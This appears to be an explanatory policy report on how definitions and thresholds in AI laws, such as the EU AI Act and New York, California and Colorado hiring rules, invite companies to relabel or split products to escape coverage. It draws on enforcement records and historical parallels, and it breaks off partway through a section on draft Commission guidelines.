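# How definitions and thresholds in AI rules invite relabelling, and how to treat systems built from exempt parts

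## What is a coverage boundary, and why avoid it?

A coverage boundary is the line between what a rule applies to and what it doesn't. Every rule has one. A tax on wine needs a definition of wine, and a law on artificial intelligence (AI) needs a definition of AI, or at least of the kinds and uses of AI that worried the lawmakers. A product on one side of the line may cost its maker several hundred thousand euros in testing and paperwork, while a very similar product on the other side costs nothing extra. Companies therefore have a reason to study the line and sometimes to move a product across it.

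The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, was the first comprehensive law on AI, and its lawmakers had to draw many such lines.

### Models, systems and the people answerable for them

An AI model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. A large language model, for instance, takes in text and produces more text. An AI system is a working product that contains one or more models plus the software people need to use them. The European Commission draws the same distinction in its *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Act, where it says that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

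*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online text, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The article now contains 70 definitions, but none for "AI agent", meaning an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as calling other software, with limited human involvement. EU law covers agents only through existing categories, chiefly that of the AI system.

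Suppose a laboratory trains a large language model and sells access to it. A software firm builds a CV-screening product on that model and sells it under its own brand, and a supermarket chain uses the product to shortlist applicants. The laboratory is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks. The software firm is the provider of an AI system, because it developed the system and put it on the market under its own name. The supermarket chain is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work. Most of the duties fall on providers.

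According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. It bans a short list of practices. High-risk systems carry the heaviest duties short of a ban, including risk management, data governance, logging, human oversight and registration in an EU database. A system can be high-risk in two ways. It can have a use listed in Annex III to the Act, which covers sensitive uses in eight areas, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It can also be a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside safety assessment. Chatbots and deepfakes carry transparency duties. The Act places no duties on other AI systems. While preparing its proposal,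 the European Commission estimated that these would make up 85% of all AI systems.

The CV screener is therefore a high-risk system, but its maker does not yet have to do anything about it. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk duties, on the ground that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties for Annex III uses had been due in August 2026. European Parliament Research reports that one of the missing standards, on quality management, came out in October 2026, while the rest were still in development. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now has these main steps:

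| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy, the first prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses |
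| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

### Three places where a boundary can lie

In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) search the Act for ways to avoid it, as a security tester probes a computer network for weaknesses. They sort these ways into three tiers, according to whether a company targets the law's scope, one of its exemptions or one of its categories.

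A company that gets outside the Act's scope escapes all its duties. The Act covers only AI systems and general-purpose models, and only if they have some link to the EU, such as being sold there or having their output used there. Yew and colleagues suggest several ways out. A firm might wrap its model in ordinary rule-based software and present the whole as conventional, which they call "reverse AI washing". It might run the model abroad and give the output to a person there, who then makes a decision that affects someone in Europe. It might also put a human between the AI's advice and the outcome, and argue that the system has no real autonomy. That last argument looks weak, since Article 3 lists recommendations among the outputs of an AI system. Seed producers did the same kind of thing when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops. They used radiation and mutagenic chemicals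 to breed plants with similar qualities that fell outside the definition.

Exemptions are gaps that lawmakers left on purpose. The Act exempts AI that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research, and it has lighter rules for open-source work. Yew and colleagues worry that a company could label commercial development as research, or release a model under an open licence while holding back what others would need to use it. They cite Japan, which killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption from whaling limits. The research exemption frees the AI it covers from the whole Act. The open-source exemption removes very few obligations, because it does not extend to prohibited or high-risk systems, or to those with transparency duties.

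A company that cannot leave the law altogether may still want a category with lighter duties. Education is a high-risk area, so a firm selling software to schools might present its product as a general-purpose model with teaching as one use among many. But a finished product with an interface is a system whatever its maker calls it, so a more workable approach is to leave education out of the intended purpose, which is the use the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Other category lines include Article 6(3), which takes some systems in listed areas out of the high-risk class, and the compute threshold, the number of arithmetic operations in training above which the law presumes that a model carries systemic risk.

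The 2026 amendment changed two category boundaries, one of which depends on time. Under the new wording, a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, and the European Parliament and Council explain in a recital that the provider determines that purpose. A component meant only for convenience or better performance has no safety function. This gives providers more say over their own classification, but a component whose failure endangers people still counts as a safety component, whatever its maker intended.

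The time boundary exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the duties start, unless their designs later change significantly. If one unit was lawfully sold before then, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. A provider of an Annex III system could launch in November 2027, leave the design unchanged and keep selling it without meeting the duties. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline to comply, in August 2030.

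Moving a business to a country with softer rules differs from relabelling and splitting, which a company can do within a single rule and without relocating. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, analyses arbitrage between countries, in which governments compete through their AI rules and companies exploit the differences between them.

### Avoidance, evasion and the ground between

Lawyers distinguish lawful avoidance from unlawful evasion. A software firm that decides not to sell its CV screener in Europe avoids the Act. A firm that sells it there once the duties apply, ignores them and lies to the authorities about what the product does evades the Act. Yew and colleagues use "avoision", a word from earlier legal scholarship, for conduct on the border between the two. Their three tests are that the conduct complies with the letter of the law, runs against its intent, and makes economic sense,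 for example because it costs less than compliance.

The tests are hard to apply. Nobody can be sure that conduct meets the letter of a new law until a court rules. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that no court had interpreted the Act when they wrote, so some of their strategies may prove implausible. Intent is even harder to judge because the lawmakers wanted both to protect people and to promote innovation. A company that uses a deliberate exemption can fairly say it is doing what they wanted.

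A more practical test is whether the risk changes. The maker of the CV screener could keep the ranking function and rename the product a "recruitment workflow assistant". This is relabelling, which means changing how a product is described or classified, but not what it does, so that a rule no longer applies. The maker could instead use separate tools to extract facts from CVs, score them and sort the list, and argue that no single tool selects anybody. This is splitting, which means dividing one product or process into parts so that each part falls outside the rule. In both cases applicants face the same ranking as before.

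The maker could also drop the scoring and sell a tool that only books interviews. This product may escape the high-risk duties too, but applicants no longer face an automated ranking. A boundary that pushes companies towards such a change is working as intended, so not every product that ends up outside a rule is a case of gaming.

### When avoidance pays

A company that looks only at money will avoid a rule when

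A + (p × F) < C

where A is the cost of avoiding the rule, p is the chance of a penalty, F is the size of the penalty and C is the cost of complying.

A small change in the chance of a penalty can change whether a company avoids a rule. Suppose compliance costs €250,000, avoidance costs €60,000 and the penalty is €15 million. If the chance of a penalty is 1%, avoidance costs €60,000 plus an expected €150,000 in penalties, or €210,000 in all, so the company avoids the rule. If the chance is 2%, the total is €360,000 and the company complies. The two options cost the same when the chance is 190,000 ÷ 15,000,000, or about 1.3%.

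These numbers are invented but close to the real range. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance with the Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, and add as much as 17% to development costs. For a breach of a provider's high-risk duties, the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If an authority imposed a tenth of the maximum fine, the tipping point would rise to nearly 13%.

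Smaller companies face a lower maximum fine. For small and medium-sized businesses, the *lower* of the two amounts applies, and the 2026 amendment extended this rule to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the official definition of a small or medium-sized business. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million could be fined at most €3 million. On the other figures above, avoidance saves it money if the chance of a fine is below about 6%.

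The p in the formula is the probability that an authority notices the product, decides to pursue it and then wins the argument about the definition. If the boundary is precise, the authority has almost no chance of winning against a company that has stayed just outside it, so p falls almost to zero. A vague boundary keeps p higher but leaves honest companies unsure what they must do. The formula omits other factors that matter to real firms, such as reputation and customers who insist on a compliant product, and these mostly favour compliance.

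### A car that became a truck

American fuel-economy rules require a higher average from a manufacturer's cars than from its light trucks. In 2001, when CBS News published *Cars, Trucks And Cheating*, the standards were 27.5 miles per gallon for cars and 20.7 for light trucks. Chrysler's PT Cruiser, a small vehicle built on the platform of the Dodge Neon car, got 27, just short of the car standard but well above the truck standard. Chrysler gave it a flat rear floor and removable back seats, and regulators accepted it as a truck.

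The PT Cruiser raised the company's truck average, which left room for SUVs that did 15 miles per gallon. Daniel Becker of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, told CBS News that each PT Cruiser allowed the sale of one more gas guzzler. That is a little high, because US law averages the fuel that vehicles burn per mile, and on that basis five PT Cruisers offset about three such SUVs.

The PT Cruiser's flat floor and removable seats were physical changes, but they did not reduce its fuel use, so the case counts as relabelling. The Environmental Protection Agency continued to treat the vehicle as a car under its pollution rules.

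In 2006 the government rewrote the fuel rules. Mayne (2006), in *CAFE Changes Stir Debate*, reported that a light truck's target would depend on its "footprint", the wheelbase multiplied by the track width, and that the PT Cruiser as then designed would no longer count as a truck five years later. A target that varies gradually with size leaves manufacturers less to gain from a small design change. But the rules kept the line between cars and trucks, along with some of its oddities. From model year 2011, according to the U.S. Department of Energy, a two-wheel-drive SUV of 6,000 pounds or less counts as a car while the four-wheel-drive version remains a light truck, and a cargo van's category depends on whether it has rear seats.

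### French firms with 49 employees

French labour law is a much better measured case. Many duties began at 50 employees, including a works council and a health and safety committee. *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate the cost of this threshold.

The number of firms normally falls smoothly as firm size increases. *Why small isn't always beautiful*, from Microeconomic Insights, shows that in 2003 data the French curve breaks at 50 employees, with too many firms just below and too few above, while the American curve has no such break.

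The economists then used the bulge to estimate what the regulations cost. They extended Robert Lucas's 1978 model, in which better managers run larger firms, and treated the regulations as a tax that begins at the fiftieth employee. According to a summary published by the Banque de France, an owner who would have chosen 50 employees may stop at 49, and a heavier tax leaves more firms just below the threshold and widens the range just above it where firms are scarce. Highly productive firms grow past the threshold and absorb the cost. From the observed firm sizes, Garicano and colleagues estimated that the regulations were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP with French wages as inflexible as they were, and 1.3% if wages could fall freely. The regulations mainly hurt workers and benefited small firms.

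The GDP figures deserve more caution than the bulge because one assumption about wages cuts them by more than half, whereas the bulge is a plain count of firms. However, the count cannot distinguish an owner who turned down work from one who put the extra staff into a second company. The firm that turned down work really is smaller, but its 49 employees still have no works council. A real change in the product or the firm therefore doesn't prove that the rule achieved what its authors wanted.

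### The AI Act's short record

Yew and colleagues relied on parallels of this kind because, as they acknowledged in 2025, they had found little documentation of companies avoiding the AI Act itself. The closest example they found was companies that described their AI as general-purpose while also turning it into products for education. This fits the pattern but does not establish a motive.

The enforcement dates explain much of this, and they still limit what anyone could document. Enforcement began only on 2 August 2026. The high-risk duties, which give companies the strongest reason to stay outside a category, do not bind any provider until December 2027, so no authority can yet have fined one for avoiding them. In the formula, C is still close to zero for the maker of a CV screener, apart from the cost of preparing.

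## When does software count as making a decision?

New York City has regulated hiring software since July 2023, more than four years before the EU's high-risk duties will apply to makers of CV screeners. The city's law covers only software that plays a large enough part in a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. California and Colorado have similar rules but set the threshold differently. A company can often change whether its software is covered by rewriting a sentence in its hiring procedure.

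Suppose a retailer receives 1,000 applications for 20 jobs and uses a tool that compares each résumé with the job advert and scores the applicant from 0 to 100. Recruiters see the score beside the résumé, and they also consider experience and interview notes. The retailer then switches the scores off and has a chatbot write a paragraph about each applicant instead. One paragraph might say that the applicant has worked in shops for six years, two of them as a supervisor, has no experience with stock software, and is a reasonable fit for the role. Recruiters learn much the same thing from the paragraph as from the score, but several laws treat the two differently.

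### New York: a score that outweighs everything else

Local Law 144 applies to an "automated employment decision tool". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that this is a computational process, derived from AI or statistical methods, that an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions about hiring or promotion. The process must also issue "simplified output", such as a score, a classification or a recommendation. An employer using a covered tool must have it independently audited every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

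The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and its rules define "substantially assist or replace" narrowly. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) lists the three situations that count: the employer relies on the simplified output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by people or based on other evidence.

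The weighting test can exempt a score that has far more influence than one it covers. If the retailer gives the score 49% of the weight and the interview 51%, the tool is outside the law. If it gives the score 21% and spreads the rest evenly over four other criteria, each of those gets 19.75% and the tool is covered. Wright and colleagues point out that two employers could use identical software and have different legal duties because of how each describes its internal process. Someone who applied to both could therefore be scored by the same tool but have the protection of an audit at only one.

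The stage at which the score is used also matters, because the law applies to screening as well as to the final choice. If recruiters open only the 100 highest-scoring résumés out of 1,000, the tool alone has rejected the other 900 applicants, whatever weight the score has later. An employer that wants to stay outside the law would have to let recruiters open any résumé, and could then say that the score only set the order in which the résumés were listed.

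The chatbot's paragraph may fall outside the law for a different reason. A few sentences of prose are not obviously "simplified output", and the department's rules exclude tools that only translate or transcribe text. But the words "a reasonable fit for the role" look like a recommendation, which probably brings the paragraph under the law. If the retailer tells the chatbot to omit those words, the summary is probably outside the law even when the recruiter reads nothing else.

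### California: two regulations, two answers

California has two sets of rules that bear on the same tool. In November 2024 the state's privacy agency proposed regulations on automated decision-making technology. The draft covered technology that would "execute a decision, replace human decisionmaking, or substantially facilitate human decisionmaking", and it defined substantial facilitation as using the output as "a key factor" in a person's decision. The retailer's score would have met that test if recruiters gave it real weight, and so would the chatbot's summary, because the test did not depend on the form of the output.

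The final regulations took effect in January 2026, and businesses have until January 2027 to meet the duties on this technology. The agency dropped the wording about facilitating human decisions. To be covered, the technology must now replace human decision-making or "substantially replace" it, meaning the business uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement". A reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If the recruiter meets these conditions, neither the score nor the summary is covered. The retailer's rejection of the 900 unopened résumés would still be covered, because nobody reviewed those rejections.

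California's Civil Rights Council, which writes the rules under the state's employment discrimination law, chose a much broader definition. Since October 2025 its rules have covered any computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" about an employment benefit. The rules give screening résumés for particular terms or patterns as an example. They cover the score, and they also cover the summary because it helps a person decide.

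One state can defend both definitions because they have different consequences. The privacy regulations give applicants new rights to notice, access and, in some cases, refusal, which burden the employer for every tool the definition covers. The civil rights rules mainly confirm that discrimination through software is still discrimination and add a duty to keep records, so they place little extra burden on an employer whose tool treats applicants fairly.

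### Colorado: from "substantial factor" to "materially influence"

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, the first comprehensive state law on AI, covered systems that make a consequential decision or are a "substantial factor" in making one, according to Alston & Bird's summary. A substantial factor was AI output that helped make the decision and could alter its outcome. The retailer's score would easily have qualified, because it did not have to outweigh any other factor.

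The Act also had an exclusion for chatbots. It covered technology that "communicates with consumers in natural language" to give information, make recommendations or answer questions, provided that a usage policy prohibited discriminatory or harmful content. The retailer's summaries would still have counted if they could change who got an interview, because the exclusion did not apply to a chatbot that was itself a substantial factor in a consequential decision.

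The Act never took effect, so this was never tested. It was due to start in February 2026 (Skadden, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, 2026), and the legislature then postponed it to June. A federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 while a legal challenge went ahead (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 12 May the legislature passed a replacement, which starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

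The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to technology that will "materially influence" a consequential decision. The technology's output must be a "non-de minimis factor", meaning more than trivial, and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. This test is still far broader than New York's and covers the score whether its weight is 21% or 49%. But the duties have changed. The 2024 Act required steps to prevent discrimination, while the new law mostly requires notices, records, an explanation after an adverse decision and a chance to have a person reconsider it.

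The law now excludes a tool that an individual uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for a person to review. A separate, stricter clause excludes summaries only if the system produces no score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. Under the stricter clause, a list of the applicant's past jobs is excluded, but a summary that calls the applicant "a reasonable fit for the role" is not. Many summaries fall between these two examples. One that mentions a gap in employment and omits a prize influences the recruiter without recommending anything.

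The legislature also rewrote the chatbot exclusion. It now applies only if nobody has marketed, configured or intended the chatbot for use in a consequential decision and its usage policy forbids such use. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot can meet its part of these conditions by adding a sentence to its terms. The retailer probably can't meet its part, because it intends to use the summaries in hiring. So the new wording seems to move the duties from the maker to the employer, which may be less able to explain how the summary was produced.

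| Definition | Score that recruiters weigh with other evidence | Chatbot summary that recruiters read |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Covered if it outweighs every other criterion or overrules them | Probably covered only if it rates or recommends |
| California privacy draft, 2024 | Covered if a key factor | Covered if a key factor |
| California privacy regulations, final | Outside, if the reviewer is properly involved | Outside, if the reviewer is properly involved |
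| California civil rights rules | Covered | Covered |
| Colorado, 2024 Act | Covered if it could alter the outcome | Covered if it could alter the outcome |
| Colorado, 2026 law | Covered if more than trivial and it affects the outcome | Outside if it only summarises; covered if it ranks, recommends or infers |

Only New York and the new Colorado law put much weight on whether the software produces a score or a paragraph. That distinction made more sense when software that judged people produced only numbers. Large language models can judge people in either form, and a user can turn one into the other with a short instruction. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) similarly describes sorting AI into traditional, generative and agentic types as useful for public understanding but a poor guide to risk and impact.

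### What a human reviewer changes

Adding a human reviewer is the easiest way to move a tool across some of these boundaries. Under California's privacy regulations, it can take the tool out of scope entirely. In New York, it helps if the employer gives the reviewer's judgement at least as much weight as the tool's score. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, similarly covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A reviewer makes no difference under California's civil rights rules or Colorado's new law. In Colorado, the tool stays covered if its output affected the result, and an applicant can request "meaningful human review" after a rejection.

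Yew and colleagues call a reviewer whom a company adds for this purpose a "human veneer". They draw a comparison with American rules on medical software. Other scholars have argued that under those rules a manufacturer can sometimes escape regulation as a medical device by placing a doctor between the software and the patient. Yew and colleagues object that people rely too much on AI advice, so the reviewer may not reduce the risk.

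Experiments on hiring suggest that people can defer to software even when the final choice is theirs. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with an unbiased one, participants picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants did too, and they followed a severely biased AI in up to 90% of cases. They were online volunteers with no stake in the hire, so professional recruiters might do better. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's earlier experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), gave 181 professional recruiters AI help of varying quality with a batch of résumés. Those with the better AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse one, apparently because they paid less attention.

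These results suggest that California's conditions are sensible on paper but hard to enforce. Superficial review also takes little time. A recruiter who spends 30 seconds on each application can get through 1,000 in a little over eight hours, and the employer can then say that a person with authority considered every one. A regulator could ask how often reviewers depart from the tool, but a low figure proves little by itself, since a careful reviewer should usually agree with a good tool. It would learn more by inserting some deliberately wrong scores and counting how many the reviewers caught.

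### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

New York's law is the best test so far of how employers respond to a boundary like this. In *NYC AI Audit Law*, Fleischer-Black could find public audit results from only five companies by mid-September 2023, ten weeks after the law came into force.

Wright and colleagues then searched systematically. They listed employers that had hired recent Cornell University graduates, firms they already knew had published audits, and the 100 top-ranked internship providers. They removed firms far from New York and drew a random sample of 391 from the rest. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages as a job seeker would. The researchers checked what the students found and wrote to the employers in case the search had missed something.

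The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time accounted for 14 of the audit reports and 12 of the notices. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had published both.

Wright and colleagues explain that an employer with no audit on its website may or may not be breaking the law, so this cannot be read as a non-compliance rate of 95%. The employer may not use such software, or may use it in a way that falls outside the law. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have an audit and have decided to keep it private. It may also have complied, by emailing notices to applicants or by posting the documents where the students did not find them. An outsider cannot tell which explanation applies, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

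The employers' replies give some idea of which explanation was common. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One of the other three said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Some companies said on their websites that they did not rely *solely* on automated tools, but the law can still cover a tool if it is the criterion with the most weight. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer that its software was not covered.

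None of this proves relabelling. An employer may sincerely believe that its recruiters make the decisions, and the answers could be unrepresentative, since only 26 employers gave any. But the law leaves the classification to the employer, which bears the cost of it and holds the only evidence of how much weight the score gets.

Employers also have a reason to hide a bad result. American regulators have long used a "four-fifths" rule of thumb, under which they may suspect discrimination if a group's selection rate is below 80% of the most successful group's. The published audits reported 386 such ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study by some of the same researchers said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, failed the test, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The most likely explanation is that employers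 published the good audits and withheld the bad ones. Local Law 144 does not forbid a biased tool, but an audit that reveals bias could help someone sue under other laws. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for not publishing an audit at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and note that a discrimination case can cost much more.

### How the city enforced the law

The fine matters only if the city imposes it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors interviewed officials, read the agency's policies and complaint records, and made test calls to 311, the city's public phone line. They also rechecked 32 companies whose published audits the agency had already reviewed.

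According to DLA Piper, 75% of the test calls about hiring tools never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer in question. The agency had found one problem among the 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same material, involving audit quality, auditor independence and how companies had posted the results.

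Those 32 companies had all published an audit, so they were already acting as if the law applied to them. The 17 potential violations are therefore evidence of careless compliance and don't show how many employers had decided the law didn't cover them. The agency was poorly equipped to find those employers. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the agency made little use of the city's technology office when judging whether a tool was covered. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, had told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law and took an "education-first approach". She also said that it had not received many complaints, as one would expect if applicants cannot tell that a covered tool was used to assess them and most callers reach the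 wrong office.

The agency told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It agreed to 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and to one in part. Among other things, it promised to handle complaints better, interview employers and see demonstrations of their tools. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the ones the Comptroller had flagged. These rejected measures are the most likely to reach an employer that has wrongly classified itself.

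The city has since become more assertive. Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the agency under Mayor Zohran Mamdani, and by October 2026 he was promising to enforce existing laws against AI companies, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to inventory their automated employment tools. The firm also expects scrutiny of pricing and subscriptions, which will compete with hiring software for the agency's attention. None of this is yet a penalty under Local Law 144. In the formula for when avoidance is worthwhile, p was close to zero for the law's first two years, and employers now have some reason to think it is rising.

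### The case for a narrow definition

Employers and software vendors have serious arguments for defining automated decisions narrowly. Almost every office program helps somebody decide something, so a law that covers any assistance could require an audit of a keyword search. If compliance costs as much for a tool with a small influence as for one that rejects people automatically, companies have less reason to keep a person in charge. A broad rule may also drive out useful tools. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* found that some New York employers had stopped using hiring tools altogether because of Local Law 144, even though nobody was enforcing it.

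Workday, a large maker of human resources software and the defendant in the discrimination case *Mobley v. Workday*, has proposed that laws cover only AI that is a "controlling" factor in a decision. This would be narrower than New York's test. A score with 40% of the weight, beside two other criteria with 30% each, is covered in New York because it outweighs each of them, but it is hard to call it controlling when the other two together can outweigh it. An employer whose recruiter signs off on each decision could nearly always say that the recruiter was in control.

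The objection about keyword searches is the easiest to answer, because lawmakers can exclude ordinary software by name. Colorado's new law excludes calculators, databases, spell-checkers and spreadsheets without machine learning, and it also exempts routine scheduling. The objection about cost is stronger, but the cost depends as much on the duties a law imposes as on its definitions. An annual independent audit of every tool with some influence would be expensive, but a notice costs much less, and a ban on discrimination costs a fair employer little beyond checking that its tool is fair.

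Several states have taken this route. Since January 2026, an Illinois employer breaks the law if its use of AI in employment decisions has the *effect* of discriminating, and Washington Legal Foundation notes that the state's definition of AI covers features inside general office software. Connecticut's law will require notices from October 2027 where a tool's output is a substantial factor in a decision, but it won't require an audit. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, makes the underlying argument for this approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that the 1964 Civil Rights Act already tests any screening device by whether it measures what the job requires. Under a rule like that, the retailer gains nothing by replacing its scores with paragraphs.

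Broad definitions still leave employers to classify their own software. A Colorado employer will decide for itself whether a summary is more than a trivial factor, and an applicant who never hears about the summary can't dispute that decision. Laws based on discriminatory effects work only if someone collects enough data on rejected applicants to show the effect. Burrows also warns that the Trump administration is attacking the part of federal law that makes such claims possible. If the attack succeeds, applicants will depend more on state rules such as those in Illinois and California.

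## Does the law see a model, a system or an in-house tool?

An employer in New York can argue about how much weight a score carries, but a company under the EU AI Act can first argue about what kind of product it has. The Act sets different duties for general-purpose AI models and AI systems, and it exempts some software that its developer is still testing. A company may therefore gain by calling its product a model, a general assistant or an internal experiment, even though the software is the same in each case.

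### What the Act asks of models and of systems

When the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it planned to regulate AI by its use, with strict duties for software that screens job applicants and none for spam filters. As Tech Policy Press explains, the Commission did not fully anticipate models that thousands of different products could share and whose risks nobody could judge from any one product. Lawmakers later added a chapter that regulates general-purpose models by what they can do.

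Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The most capable models, chiefly those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, count as having systemic risk. Their providers must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. A different list of duties applies to high-risk systems.

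| | General-purpose model | High-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| Why the Act covers it | It can do many different tasks | Its intended purpose is on a list, or it is a safety component of a regulated product |
| Main duties | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data; with systemic risk, also testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | Risk management, data governance, logging, human oversight, registration |
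| Start | August 2025 | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Enforcer | The Commission's AI Office | National authorities |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The same |

Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) describes the split between enforcers and notes that it has exceptions. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, the AI Office can also ask a provider to withdraw a model from the market in serious cases.

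The maximum fine is the same for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, so a company that changes the label gains a different set of duties. Suppose a product marks school essays. The provider of a high-risk system would have to check the training data for bias against some groups of pupils, keep logs detailed enough to reconstruct a disputed mark, and design the product so that a teacher could overrule it. The provider of a general-purpose model would have to describe how it trained the model and, if the model is very capable, check whether it could help someone attack a computer network. The model duties would not require anyone to check whether the marks are fair.

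Until December 2027, the model label is the more burdensome one, because the model duties are in force and the high-risk duties are not. A company that prefers to be called a model provider today is preparing for when the high-risk duties take effect.

### When a model becomes a system

Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, a model becomes a system when someone adds parts such as a user interface. A laboratory that lets developers send text to its model through a programming interface supplies a model. If it also offers the public a chat window for the same model, it supplies a system as well, though the extra code may cost very little compared with training.

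Under recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own product, the model duties continue to apply alongside the system duties. A software firm that builds on somebody else's model usually has only the system duties.

The Act does not mention AI agents, but they fit into the same scheme. The European Commission's help-site answer *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model, and that it will count as a system because it usually has some form of interface. Both sets of rules therefore apply. The Commission says it cannot be more precise than "typically" because people use the word "agent" for many different things.

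Some agents interact only with other programs and have no user interface. They probably still count as systems, since Article 3 requires outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments, and an agent's actions do that.

The ability to use software tools has different legal consequences for a model and for a system. A model's autonomy and tool use can lead the European Commission to designate it as having systemic risk. The provider of an agent system must obey the bans on harmful manipulation and, if people deal with the agent directly, tell them that it is an AI. But the agent is high-risk only if its intended purpose is on the list of high-risk uses. The provider of an agent that can do almost anything on a computer, but is not sold for a particular purpose, may therefore have fewer duties than the provider of a narrow tool for sorting CVs. The Commission calls its views on agents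 preliminary and has invited bids for work on testing agents' safety.

### An essay marker sold as a general assistant

Yew and colleagues use education to show how a company might exploit the gap between the two sets of duties. A firm that sells AI to schools could present it as general-purpose. At worst, the AI would then be classed as a model with systemic risk, which by their count carries fewer requirements than a high-risk system. The firm would have the same access to schools and possibly the same effect on them.

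The example works only for some products, because Annex III lists only particular school uses, such as choosing which applicants to admit, assessing what students have learned and watching for cheating in exams. High-risk duties apply to an essay marker if its marks count towards a final grade, but a lesson planner has none to escape.

Relabelling an essay-marking tool as a model won't work, because teachers use the tool through a website. Its maker has probably also licensed the underlying model from a laboratory, so the firm has no general-purpose model of its own to offer.

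The firm does better to call the product a "writing assistant" for anyone who works with text. The assistant is still a system, but it is high-risk only if its intended purpose includes a listed use, and the provider's documents determine that purpose. So the firm deletes the word "marking" from its brochure but leaves the function in the software, expecting teachers to find it. The school may then take on some of the provider's obligations, because Article 25 can apply them to an organisation that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Those obligations can include documenting the training data, which is difficult for a school that bought the software.

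### The Commission's answer in paragraph 12

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published for consultation on 19 May 2026, address this tactic in paragraph 12 of the general principles.

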